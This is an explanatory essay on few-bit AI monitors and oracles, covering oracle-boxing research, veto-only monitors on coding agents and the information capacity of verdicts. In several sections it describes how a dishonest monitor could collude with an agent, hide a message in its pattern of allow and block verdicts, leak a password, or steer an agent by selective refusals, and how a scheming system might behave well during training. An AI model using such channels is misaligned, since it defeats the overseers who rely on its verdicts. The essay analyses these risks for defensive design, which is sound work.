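# Few-bit oracles as monitors and auditors of other AI systems

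## What a few-bit monitor is and where the idea comes from

A few-bit monitor is an AI system that reads what another AI system is about to do, or has just done, and judges it by choosing from a very short fixed list of answers, such as "allow" or "block", or a whole number from 0 to 100. AI agents now take more actions than any human staff could read through, so the obvious choice is to have another AI read them. That AI may be no more trustworthy than the first, and restricting its answers looks like a simple precaution.

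The vocabulary comes mostly from research on AI safety. An *oracle* is an AI system whose only permitted action is answering questions, so it can affect the world only through the person or software that reads its answers. A *few-bit oracle* is an oracle that picks each answer from a short fixed list. A *monitor* judges another AI system's individual actions, before or soon after they happen, while an *auditor* judges a body of records, or a whole model, after the fact. The answer either one returns is a *verdict*. Many monitors and auditors write long explanations, and these are not few-bit oracles, even if the last line of the explanation is short.

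### A coding agent and a database

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs commands on its own, to free disk space on a server. The agent finds a large database called "orders_old" that nobody has touched for months and proposes to delete it. The database may be an abandoned copy, or the accounts department may still open it once a year despite its name. Before the command runs, a small program intercepts it and passes the case to a second model, which may answer only "allow" or "block".

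The second model needs a description of the agent's task and of the action the agent now proposes. The command alone is rarely enough to judge by, since the same line of code can be useful cleanup in one company and a disaster in another. The monitor is therefore usually given a record of the agent's earlier steps too, and it may be given the agent's reasoning. Many current models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language before they act, and this text is called the *chain of thought*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends reading it for signs of an intent to misbehave, but grants that some misbehaviour will be missed and that future training methods might make this kind of monitoring unworkable. If the agent has written that the accounts department probably still needs the table but that the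 task mentions only disk space, the monitor has evidence of a problem.

*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read an agent's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only its actions. The researchers also tested a weak monitor judging a stronger agent, the case that matters most for oversight. Giving the weak monitor more computing time to think improved its judgments, and they improved faster with added time when it could also read the agent's reasoning.

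A few-bit monitor can read hundreds of pages and think at length, but its output is limited to a few bits. Engineers undermine that limit if they routinely read the monitor's reasoning to see why it output "block", because the reasoning becomes a second, much wider output channel. Follow-up questions to the agent, which *Monitoring Monitorability* found useful, create the same problem if the monitor composes them freely. They fit the few-bit format if somebody else writes them in advance.

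A verdict has no effect until something acts on it. In the example, the program holding the command runs it on "allow" and refuses on "block". The company could also have "block" wake an engineer, who then decides. Either way, this is a *veto-only monitor*, meaning that its verdict can stop an action but cannot start or change one. A mistaken "allow" therefore lets through only what the agent had already proposed. If the monitor blocks the command by mistake, the disk stays full for another day, which is tolerable here. A mistaken block would be more harmful in other work, such as an urgent security repair, where it would leave the vulnerability open.

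The timing of the verdict also matters. *Do AI models want to be monitored* cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No chain-of-thought monitor was running on those evaluations, and the misbehaviour came to light only after the models had compromised third parties' systems. An auditor who reads the records at that point can help establish what happened, but can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

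### Counting the bits

A bit is the amount of information in one choice between two options. A format with *N* possible answers can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, the number of yes/no choices needed to pick out one of them. The most common formats compare as follows.

| Format of the answer | Possible answers | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| "Allow" or "block" | 2 | 1 |
| "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3 | about 1.6 |
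| Whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | about 6.7 |
| Probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | about 10 |
| Written report of 500 words | a number with some 900 digits | about 3,000 |

The last row is a rough estimate. Five hundred words of English are about 3,000 characters, and good compression reduces English to roughly one bit per character. Even with that compression, a short report contains more than four hundred times as many bits as a score.

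These figures are upper limits. A monitor that answers "allow" nearly every time conveys much less than one bit per answer on average, because the reader could have guessed most of its answers. For safety, the upper limit is still the right figure to use, because it measures how much a hostile system could convey if it chose its answers for that purpose. The limit applies to each answer, so a monitor that judges ten thousand actions a day could convey up to ten thousand times as much each day.

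A score carries more information than a flag. It is usually a *suspicion score*, the monitor's estimate of how likely an action is to be harmful or forbidden. The company can turn the score into a flag by picking a *threshold*, the score above which it flags or blocks the action. If the threshold is 80 and the deletion scores 85, the command does not run. That decision depends on a single bit, but anyone who reads the log still sees all 6.7 bits of the score.

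Where to put the threshold depends on how the monitor errs. Suppose the company keeps a year of the agent's proposed actions, and someone later works out which were bad. The *base rate* is the share of all actions that were bad, which is tiny for a reasonably well-behaved agent. The *catch rate* is the share of bad actions that the monitor flagged. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it flagged. People often confuse this with the share of alarms that are false, which is often far larger when bad actions are rare. A lower threshold catches more of the bad deletions but also holds up more of the harmless ones, and a threshold low enough to block everything gives a perfect catch rate but prevents the agent from doing any work.

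### From oracles to judges of oracles

Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguish two meanings of "oracle" in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*. An oracle can be a modest component that a larger system consults about one subject, or a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, that only answers questions. The monitors that companies can build today are more like the component, but the reasons for keeping their answers short come from the early writing on superintelligent oracles, which was not about coding agents.

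The LessWrong wiki's page *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The fullest early treatment is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which examines the proposal to build a very powerful AI that acts only by answering questions. It found that considerable problems remained, mainly that an answer can itself be a way of getting things done. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded three out of five human gatekeepers to release it, though each would have gained ten dollars by refusing.

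Restricting the answers was one of several proposed precautions. According to the companion paper, an oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would probably need considerably longer to manipulate anyone. The paper argues that giving a probability to three significant figures would raise the risk, though the better answers might save some follow-up questions. It ranks restrictions on what the oracle may read as less useful, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from any question. That ranking suits monitors rather well, since limiting what a monitor can read also limits what it can judge. Sarma and Hay list the yes/no restriction alongside physical confinement, simulated worlds and resetting the system after each question. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) then gave the short-answer oracle a formal design, with a single yes/no answer as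 the extreme case.

In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, in a LessWrong post titled *Contest*. Entrants who wanted a short-answer oracle had to supply the list of permitted answers and a way to check them afterwards. Many of the more ambitious questions, such as "Can we trust you?", failed this rule. Several entries were questions about another AI. The shortest asked whether to release an AI that its makers were already convinced was safe. A commenter objected that there was no obvious way to reward an oracle for judging this correctly, so whoever asked might end up with a system that met the reward criteria but was not itself friendly. Another entrant proposed giving an oracle the schematics of a second oracle and asking for an input that would make the second one misbehave. Anyone can check that answer by trying it in isolation, but the answer is unrestricted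 text.

The entry closest to a few-bit monitor proposed a "Meta-Oracle", which would read the code of another oracle and return 1 for safe or 0 for unsafe. Most of the entry describes how to test whether the Meta-Oracle can be trusted. Experimenters send a 1 or a 0 to a separate system, the generator, which writes the code of a safe oracle for a 1 or a malevolent one for a 0. They wipe its memory after each turn. They use several different generators to fill a large database, so that the generators cannot easily coordinate. Nobody runs the programs, and no human reads them. The Meta-Oracle then evaluates each program in the database, and the experimenters compare its answers with the bits they sent. If the two lists differ, a generator or the Meta-Oracle is faulty or hostile, and the experimenters discard all of them. If the lists match over a long enough run, confidence in the Meta-Oracle's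 next answer should reach any level the experimenters want; the entrant mentions 99.999 per cent.

The entrant added two variations. In one, many Meta-Oracles with no memory and no contact with one another judge the same code, and the experimenters discard any small minority that dissents. The idea is that Meta-Oracles that cannot communicate will find it easiest to agree on the truth. In the other, Meta-Oracles read one another's code, and the experimenters include some deliberately malevolent ones so that approving every one is not a safe strategy. The entrant conceded that the scheme was still vulnerable.

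The first problem is with the labels. A generator that receives a 1 has to be able to write a safe oracle, but anyone with a generator that did so reliably could use its output without the judge. Agreement between the generators and the judge might mean that both are right, or that both apply the same mistaken standard of safety. The number of tests required is also a problem. Supporting an error rate below one in 100,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 correct verdicts in a row. Over that many cases, an honest judge that errs once in a thousand would produce about 300 mismatches and be discarded along with the dishonest ones.

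*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had proposed asking only questions that humans could answer themselves given enough time, then picking a thousand of the answers at random for exhaustive checking. Because the picking happens after the oracle has answered, the oracle cannot choose to be honest only on the questions that will be checked. The Meta-Oracle's database, however, consists entirely of tests, so a hostile judge that could recognise a generator's output might pass all 300,000 and then lie about the first real candidate.

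The Meta-Oracle did not win a prize. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* lists two joint winners for short-answer questions: Wei Dai, for an oracle that predicts crime, and a user named William_S, for one that criticises plans. But the Meta-Oracle entry contains most of what a few-bit monitor needs: an AI to judge, a one-bit verdict, and a test on cases where somebody already knows the answer.

It also rests on two claims that people make for few-bit monitors in general. One is that a verdict on another AI is very useful per bit. Safe short answers are easy to imagine, but few of them are clearly useful. Arbital's *Oracle* page gives the example of a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and adds that nobody can see how to save the world with it. "Block" seems more useful because someone already has to decide whether to let the action proceed. The verdict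 can determine whether the company keeps its database, and the monitor may have read a hundred pages that no engineer had time for. The bit's value depends on how often the monitor is right and how often its verdict changes what happens.

The other claim is that such a verdict is hard to misuse. A dishonest veto-only monitor can give only two answers, so it can't argue, instruct or propose anything. But the commenter who objected to asking an oracle about the release of another AI also warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit." If the agent is trying to cause harm and the monitor is colluding with it, one "allow" at the right moment is enough.

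## What a short output prevents

If a single "allow" can be enough for a disaster, the case for short answers has to rest on what they rule out, not on their being harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke work this out in a model they call the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would gain from escaping. A design that holds against such a system should also hold against weaker ones, so nobody has to guess how good future systems will be at manipulating people.

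### The low-bandwidth oracle

The oracle in the model is a *reward-maximiser*, a system that picks whichever output it expects to bring it the most reward. For each question, it chooses one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. Outputs o₁ to oₙ are ordinary answers, which end the exchange and earn at most a moderate reward. The output *e* is an answer that eventually leads somebody to release the oracle. It might work through bribery, blackmail, a show of benevolence, or advice whose side effects nobody foresees. The model requires only that at least one such output exists. A free oracle collects the maximum possible reward, and every ordinary answer earns strictly less, so a capable oracle outputs *e* whatever the question.

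Harsher penalties for bad answers wouldn't change this, because a free oracle no longer has to accept them. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead take *e* off the menu. The designers write a list *L* of permitted answers that leaves *e* out, and the oracle has to choose from the list. It would still do better with *e*, but the best it can now get is the reward for a good answer. (Their other design, which rewards the oracle only for answers that nobody reads, works on the motive instead.)

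The list also forms part of the question. If *L* is a list of companies, the question might be whose shares will do best next week, and the oracle's reward could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. With eleven companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the runner-up earns 0.9, and naming the worst earns 0.

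To check that *e* is not on the list, the designers can think about each answer if there are only a handful. For a longer list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. This estimate, the weakest part of the design, is a guess about what a superintelligence could do with a few words. A yes-or-no answer leaves much less to guess about, and they think either answer is highly unlikely to free the oracle.

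A list protects against only one answer at a time. Protecting against a series of answers requires the oracle's reward to be *episodic*, meaning that it depends on one answer only. Each episode starts with the question and ends when the oracle receives its reward, and the oracle gains nothing from later events. An oracle that did gain from later events could accept a lower reward for a poor answer and use that answer as the first piece of a longer message.

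Wiping the oracle's memory after each question, one of the precautions that Sarma and Hay list, makes a drawn-out plan harder to carry out but still possible. An oracle that gains from later events can follow such a plan without memory if it can work out what its earlier copies did and what its later copies will do. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat one oracle whose reward is spread over many questions as similar to many oracles that answer one question each, and those can work together.

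A harder problem with episodic reward is that designers choose the reward but not the goals that training produces. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, uses the term "beyond-episode goals" for goals that concern what happens after the episode ends. It borrows a toy example of a robot that gets an episodic reward for going to place A but has a long-term goal of reaching place B. The robot goes to A for as long as training could still alter its goal, and then it goes to B. A monitor could in principle do the same, giving correct verdicts throughout training and a false one later, when the verdict matters. Episodic motivation is an assumption in the mathematical model, but somebody would have to show that a real monitor has it.

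### Safe answers that combine badly

Suppose the designers are confident that no message of up to 5 bits is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so picking one takes 10 bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the last 5. Each oracle has a list *L* of 32 permitted messages, all of them safe. But people read the two messages as a pair, and nobody has judged the 1,024 possible pairs, written *L* × *L*. A pair could be dangerous even though each message in it is safe on its own.

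If one of those pairs would get both oracles released, neither can send it alone, but they may manage to send it together even if they can't communicate. Suppose a fully correct answer gives each oracle a reward of 1, release is worth 10 to each, and a mismatched pair gives them nothing. Let *p* be the probability one oracle assigns to the other sending its half of the dangerous message. Sending the matching half then has an expected reward of 10*p*, and sending the correct half has one of 1 − *p*. The dangerous half is the better choice for the oracle when *p* exceeds 1/11, and this threshold is lower if release is worth more than 10. The oracles must also settle on the same message, which is harder if several would work, but two copies of the same system would probably reason alike.

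This depends on nobody being able to judge the first half until the second half arrives. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying each answer before asking for the next. The experimenters run the first oracle, check its 5 bits, assign its reward and shut it down before starting the second. If the first half is wrong, the first oracle now loses its reward, and no later event can make up for the loss.

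I think a small gap remains even so.

The correct first half may also be the opening of the dangerous message. If the two are unrelated, the chance of this is 1 in 32. The second oracle can then complete the message by itself. A program that checks the second half before anyone reads the two halves together would remove this weakness.

Verification suits questions that can be broken into parts with checkable answers. A monitor's work can rarely be broken up this way, because the monitor must judge each command before anyone knows whether the previous one did any harm. Each verdict contains only a few bits, but thousands of verdicts together can carry much more information.

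### One veto at its worst

A monitor that can answer only "allow" or "block" might review a single action proposed by a coding agent. "Allow" is only as safe as the proposal it answers, even though neither answer looks capable of manipulating anyone. If the agent proposes to copy the monitor's own program to an outside server, "allow" is the output *e*, and it is a permitted answer only one bit long. A limit on output length can't exclude it, because the agent's proposal already specifies what to do.

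The arrangement is still defensible, because without a monitor the agent would have made the copy. A veto-only monitor is best compared with having no monitor, and there are four cases.

| Proposed action | Verdict | Compared with no monitor | From an honest monitor | From a dishonest monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Allow | No change | The usual verdict | A way to earn trust |
| Good | Block | Lost work | A false alarm | Sabotage |
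| Bad | Allow | No change, since the harm happens either way | A miss | Help for the agent |
| Bad | Block | Harm avoided | The usual verdict | A way to earn trust |

Honest monitors do produce the outcomes in the two middle rows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor on the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Its first stage outputs a single yes or no, and a second stage reasons at length about any action the first stage flags. In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A dishonest monitor, unlike an honest one, can choose which errors to make.

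Its choice is still between the same two outcomes. Let *v* be the value of carrying the action out, compared with leaving things as they are, so that *v* is positive for a good action and negative for a bad one. Without a monitor the company gets *v*. With a dishonest monitor it gets either *v* or 0, and at worst the smaller of the two. Having the monitor therefore costs the company at most

v − min(v, 0),

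which equals *v* for a good action and 0 for a bad one. The monitor can deprive the company of useful work, but it can't add a harm that the agent had not already proposed. The lost work may be valuable, since for an urgent security repair *v* includes the break-in that it would have prevented.

### What the comparison assumes

This result holds only if stopping is safe, the agent behaves as it would unmonitored, the monitor's presence doesn't lead people to take more risks, and nothing leaves the monitor except its verdict. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary use.

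Suppose an agent is repairing a company's damaged table of orders. It copies the undamaged rows into a new table, deletes the damaged one, and renames the new table so that the website can find it. A monitor allows the deletion but blocks the renaming. The website can no longer find an orders table, so every purchase fails. Under the formula, this is only lost work, since the renaming was very valuable at that moment. But the company is worse off than if the agent had never started or if there had been no monitor. The damage resulted from two verdicts, neither of which looks alarming alone, so this is a very small example of the *L* × *L* problem.

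Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people halt running systems, points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without good reason can injure riders, and that operators must shut down a process plant in sequence. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state" but, as Perez observes, doesn't specify what counts as one. Many deployed agents also have no way to undo what they have done.

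Deleting an agent's last few steps from its record doesn't fully roll them back. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it doesn't undo file writes or requests the agent has already sent. Leftover working data can also survive on the server that runs the model. In 25 of 63 audited cases, such data from an abandoned attempt changed a later protected decision, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the request.

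One partial answer is to have the monitor judge the whole repair as a single action, so that "block" comes before anything has changed. Anthropic does this for commands that the agent chains together on one line. Another is to reverse the unfinished work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes reversal in its definition of interruptibility and makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for it. This separation matters because if "block" triggered a rollback, the verdict would start an action. The monitor would then no longer be veto-only, and a dishonest one could erase good work.

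A monitor's refusal can change what an agent does, because most agents don't give up after one. When Anthropic's monitor blocks an action, Claude Code receives the denial with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops the agent and asks a human, or ends the session if none is available. Most false alarms therefore cause only a single retry. Retrying also gives a dishonest monitor some influence over what the agent tries next. Suppose the agent proposes to archive an old database before deleting it. The monitor blocks the archiving as an unapproved transfer of data, then allows the agent to delete the database without the copy it would have kept if unmonitored.

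Indirect evidence suggests that supervision can change an agent's behaviour in ways other than preventing bad actions. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) compared 300 runs of Claude Code with a set of written rules drawn from past failures to 300 runs without them. Reviewers judged that the rules prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs, but also left legitimate work unfinished in 55 and caused new abnormal behaviour in 7. The rules were only instructions and could not block anything, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a veto.

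People also behave differently once they have a monitor, and often they install it for that reason. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked its users to approve commands and file changes, and they accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the monitor now replaces those prompts by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the time between interruptions is nine times longer than under the previous default. It also reports that the monitor caught more dangerous actions in internal evaluations than developers did when clicking through prompts, so giving Claude Code more freedom may well be justified if the monitor is honest.

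A rough calculation shows how much depends on that "if". Suppose that because of the monitor, people let the agent attempt *k* times as many dangerous actions without reviewing them, and the monitor misses a share *m* of these. For every dangerous action that would have gone through before, *km* now go through. At a miss rate of 17 per cent, the monitor reduces harm as long as *k* is below about six. But a dishonest monitor can raise *m* to 1 at any time, and then any *k* above 1 leaves people worse off than they were without it. This calculation does not estimate Claude Code's risk, because going nine times longer between interruptions does not mean nine times as many dangerous actions.

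The last condition, that only the verdict leaves the monitor, is easy to give up for convenience. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a monitor with three labels: allowed, unrelated and unsafe. When the monitor blocks an action, it also writes a brief explanation, which the agent reads before proposing something else. The benchmark scores only the label, but in use the monitor can also send the agent text. A dishonest monitor could use the explanation to give instructions, for example by writing that the action would be acceptable if the agent first switched off logging. Even a bare verdict can carry extra information if the monitor controls when it arrives, which is a reason to release every verdict after the same delay.

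### Manipulation and the false "safe"

A dishonest monitor with unrestricted output could argue that the rules are out of date, flatter the engineer on duty, or propose a "fix" that serves its own ends. Short answers limit this kind of manipulation, and experiments on persuasion support the general idea.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI systems against champion debaters in written conversations about British policy. The AI beat the debaters, and after they had trained against it, it still moved people's opinions 4.1 percentage points further than they did. The researchers then held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, about 51 words and a minute and a half per message, and its advantage fell to zero. Because they restricted speed and length together, the experiment doesn't show how much each mattered. *The Levers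 of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) suggests that the amount of information matters most. Across 91,000 conversations, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the density of such claims explained 44 per cent of the variation between experimental conditions.

The restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, but its six messages of 51 words contained nearly 2,000 bits, at roughly one bit per character. A one-bit monitor, which can output only "allow" or "block", cannot make even one supporting claim, so it cannot use the method of persuasion that worked best in these studies.

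Shortening a monitor's answer does not prevent a false "safe". A lie in reply to a yes/no question takes as many bits as the truth, and the monitor's possible answers must include "allow" or the agent could never act. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of labels and explanations separately. About 1,200 people saw statements, some of them news headlines, each with an AI's judgment that it was true or false. Some people saw only this label, and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. On a five-point scale, a false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations added another 0.32 and 0.72 to these effects. In both cases, about 70 per cent of the combined effect came from the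 label, which a few-bit monitor still provides.

Showing people more of an AI's output can make its advice more convincing without making its errors easier to spot. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some of them also saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on photographs and the other on specifications. When the assessments agreed, people followed the advice more often, although agreement made it no more likely to be correct. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change people's decisions.

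The damage from a false "allow" depends on how much people rely on it. A company can give its agent only the permissions it would grant without a monitor, and keep the same human checks. A false "allow" then leaves the company no worse off than it would be without a monitor, and every correct "block" is a gain. The drawback is that engineers still have to approve commands by hand, which is the work they installed the monitor to avoid.

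## How verdicts add up

Limiting each verdict to one bit does not limit the total number of bits a monitor can send. Over months, a dishonest monitor could encode a long message in its pattern of "allow" and "block" verdicts for anyone able to see them. It could also block proposals until the agent happened to suggest the one the monitor preferred.

### The information in a long series

A yes/no answer carries a full bit only if both answers are equally likely. If a monitor blocks 1 per cent of actions, a reader who guesses "allow" every time is right 99 times in 100, so most verdicts contain almost no news. An answer with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Here each "block" carries about 6.6 bits and each "allow" about 0.014. The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is the *entropy* of the verdict:

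H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where *p* is now the flag rate, the share of all actions that the monitor flags. At a flag rate of 1 per cent, the entropy is 0.081 bits.

Ten million such verdicts carry at most about 808,000 bits, or 101 kilobytes. A monitor that judges ten thousand actions a day takes just under three years to produce that many verdicts, and one that judges a million a day takes ten days. If English is compressed to one bit per character, 101 kilobytes holds about 135,000 words, the length of a long novel. At a flag rate of 50 per cent, ten million verdicts carry at most 1.25 megabytes.

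Anthropic also measured the first stage of Claude Code's monitor by itself. That stage is told to err towards blocking, and it flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4 per cent for both stages together.

| Flag rate | Where it comes from | Bits per verdict, at most | Ten million verdicts, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Claude Code, both stages | 0.038 | 47 kilobytes |
| 1% | The example above | 0.081 | 101 kilobytes |
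| 8.5% | Claude Code, first stage alone | 0.42 | 524 kilobytes |
| 50% | The highest possible entropy | 1 | 1,250 kilobytes |

The lower figures hold only if somebody keeps the flag rate low, because a hostile monitor could send more information by blocking half of everything. A company can check the rate every week and investigate when it climbs, but it would then have to work out whether the monitor or the agents were misbehaving. A strict quota on blocks would fail when the agents started doing something terrible, because the monitor might need to block more actions than the quota allowed.

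A monitor that used the whole capacity for its message would also be useless as a monitor, because it would choose which actions to block based on the message and not on whether they were bad. A test on cases with known answers would expose it. A more careful monitor might judge honestly nearly all the time and use only a hundredth of the capacity, which would still let it send about a kilobyte, or some 1,300 words, over ten million verdicts.

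### Choosing by refusing

The monitor can also influence events without sending anyone a message. Suppose an agent has to back up a customer database and proposes one destination at a time, and the monitor approves or blocks each one with a single bit. One in 1,024 of the agent's proposals would put the copy on a server that outsiders can reach. If a dishonest monitor blocks all the others and the agent keeps proposing until something passes, the copy ends up on the exposed server.

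Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring this kind of choice in bits. The number of bits is log₂ of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the chooser's own standards, as the actual one. The monitor in the example got a one-in-1,024 outcome, so it exerted 10 bits of choice over the result. This fits with the entropy calculation, in which the agent needs 1,024 proposals on average and each verdict carries about 0.011 bits because "allow" comes up once in 1,024 times. The full run of verdicts therefore carries about 11.4 bits.

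If the agent instead makes one proposal and drops it when the monitor blocks it, the monitor can reduce the chance of the exposed backup from 1 in 1,024 to zero, but can't raise it. In general, if the agent may make up to *k* proposals, a dishonest monitor can multiply the chance of any particular action by at most *k*, which is log₂ *k* bits of choice. Dropping a blocked proposal means *k* = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

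Claude Code's cap of three denials in a row sets *k* at 3 for each action, or about 1.6 bits. The cap of twenty denials per session still lets the monitor send many bits, because it can choose when to use them. In a session with 1,000 allowed actions, there are about 2¹³³ ways to place nineteen denials, so the pattern could carry up to 133 bits. That many denials would be conspicuous, though. Anthropic reports that only about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, contain any denial.

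These limits assume that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, but most agents learn from refusals. If the agent asks whether to store the backup in Europe and takes "block" to mean "somewhere else", it is treating the veto as an answer. When each question halves the remaining options, as in the game of twenty questions, the monitor can pick one destination out of 1,024 with only ten verdicts, conveying the same 10 bits. After a denial, Claude Code's agent probably does something between retrying blindly and narrowing the options this efficiently.

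A colluding agent needs none of this, since it can simply propose the exposed server first.

### Whether permitted answers measure influence

Counting bits is useful for safety only if a system with few bits of choice has little influence. *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) relies on something like this assumption, and the comments under the post contain a good argument about it.

Fischer imagines an oracle that is extremely good at finding solutions but may have its own goals. Someone asks it for a design that meets a given standard. Let *S* be the set of answers that meet the standard, and *D* the subset that is dangerous. Fischer assumes *D* is far smaller than *S*, because an answer that secretly serves another goal has to be highly optimised for it, and highly optimised answers are rare.

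The method forbids most answers at random. The user picks a random hash function, a rule that assigns each possible answer one of *m* numbers, and accepts only the answers assigned one particular number. Each answer has a 1 in *m* chance of being permitted. If |S| is the number of acceptable answers and |D| is the number of those that are dangerous, the chance that any dangerous answer is permitted is at most |D|/m, and the chance that no acceptable answer is permitted is at most about m/|S|. Suppose there are a trillion acceptable answers, a thousand of them dangerous, and *m* is 100 million. The oracle then has about 10,000 permitted answers, and the chance that even one of them is dangerous is at most 1 in 100,000. The oracle can still choose among the 10,000, which gives it about 13 bits.

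If *m* is as large as *S*, about one answer remains and the oracle has almost no choice. This is close to picking an acceptable answer at random, as Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, announced Taylor's paper in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction *q* of the available actions instead of taking the best one. This makes any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,024 has the same 10 bits as the monitor that chose the backup server.

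In the comments, the writer Gwern objected that harm doesn't have to be rare or difficult. Gwern imagined an oracle that plans a cure for cancer and never thinks about escaping. The plan involves ordinary databases, nobody sets a proper password on them, and within hours strangers have copied the oracle off the internet. Fischer replied that this threat comes from people and accidents and is much easier to defend against than a superintelligence, for instance by keeping the oracle's computer offline.

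Gwern then supposes that the oracle is malicious and uses one bit to choose between two respectable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. Gwern says MongoDB has the worse record on default passwords. The oracle makes its own release nearly certain by always choosing MongoDB, while reviewers see only sensible arguments for a popular product.

Another commenter pointed out that Gwern's oracle can choose an important bit, whereas under Fischer's method it would have to choose between two complete answers left over by chance. Fischer agreed, adding that measuring optimisation in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

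Suppose a share *b* of all acceptable answers is harmful, and the oracle chooses among *N* of them picked at random. The probability that at least one of the *N* is harmful is at most *N* × *b*, so each bit of choice at most doubles the risk. If half of all plans use the leaky database, a choice between two random plans raises the oracle's chance of release from 50 to 75 per cent. If one plan in a billion is harmful, the same choice raises the risk to two in a billion. Gwern is therefore right about tasks where harmful answers are common, and Fischer about tasks where they are rare. Another commenter doubted that harmful answers are ever rare for very ambitious tasks, since the technology these tasks call for could often be used to take over the world.

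A monitor is in a worse position than Fischer's oracle, because no hash function determines what its bit is about. When an agent asks to install MongoDB, the monitor's verdict is the important bit in Gwern's story. *How to measure optimisation power*, another LessWrong post, makes the related objection that bits measure how hard a result would be to find, not how good it is. An AI might spend thousands of bits on a trivial improvement. Yudkowsky's own post has an example of the reverse, in which one bit is enough to set a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed.

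A few leaked bits can also give a colluding agent much more power if they unlock something. If a 50-bit password protects a connection that can carry a million bits, anyone who learns the password can use the whole connection. A monitor that had seen the password in an agent's records could pass it on in about 620 verdicts at a 1 per cent flag rate. This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's proof, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, that each bit a control device gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one extra bit. The theorem limits how much the device can reduce uncertainty, not how many different results it can bring about.

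One commenter on Fischer's post noted that an oracle can convey a bit per question by choosing whether to answer, and asked: "Can you conquer the world in one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less? Maybe." Fischer thought it could be a good deal worse than a kilobyte if refusals led people to ask different questions or relax the restriction. For example, if the oracle returns nothing at *m* = 100 million, the user might try again with a smaller *m*, which permits more answers. The oracle can keep withholding good answers until a dangerous one is permitted. Fischer suggests comparing several oracles to catch this, but concedes that the comparison fails if all sufficiently capable oracles adopt the same strategy. A monitor has the same opportunity when engineers respond to a string of blocks by loosening an agent's permissions.

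### Lowering the total

The easiest way to reduce the number of bits is to remove free text. A 500-word reason holds about 3,000 bits, as much as 37,000 verdicts at a 1 per cent flag rate. Without a reason, however, the agent doesn't know what to change and an engineer can't easily recognise a false alarm. Choosing the reason from a fixed list keeps much of the benefit of giving one. Claude Code's monitor has more than twenty default rules for what to block. Naming one rule out of twenty adds 4.3 bits, but only to verdicts that block something, so at a 1 per cent flag rate the average rises from 0.081 to 0.124 bits per verdict.

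Scores can carry more information than flags. Ten million whole-number scores from 0 to 100 can carry 8.3 megabytes, and a five-level scale reduces this to 2.9. A program could also turn each score into a flag and delete the score before anyone sees it, but then the company can't rank the flagged cases by urgency and has to rerun the monitor on the old records to apply a different threshold.

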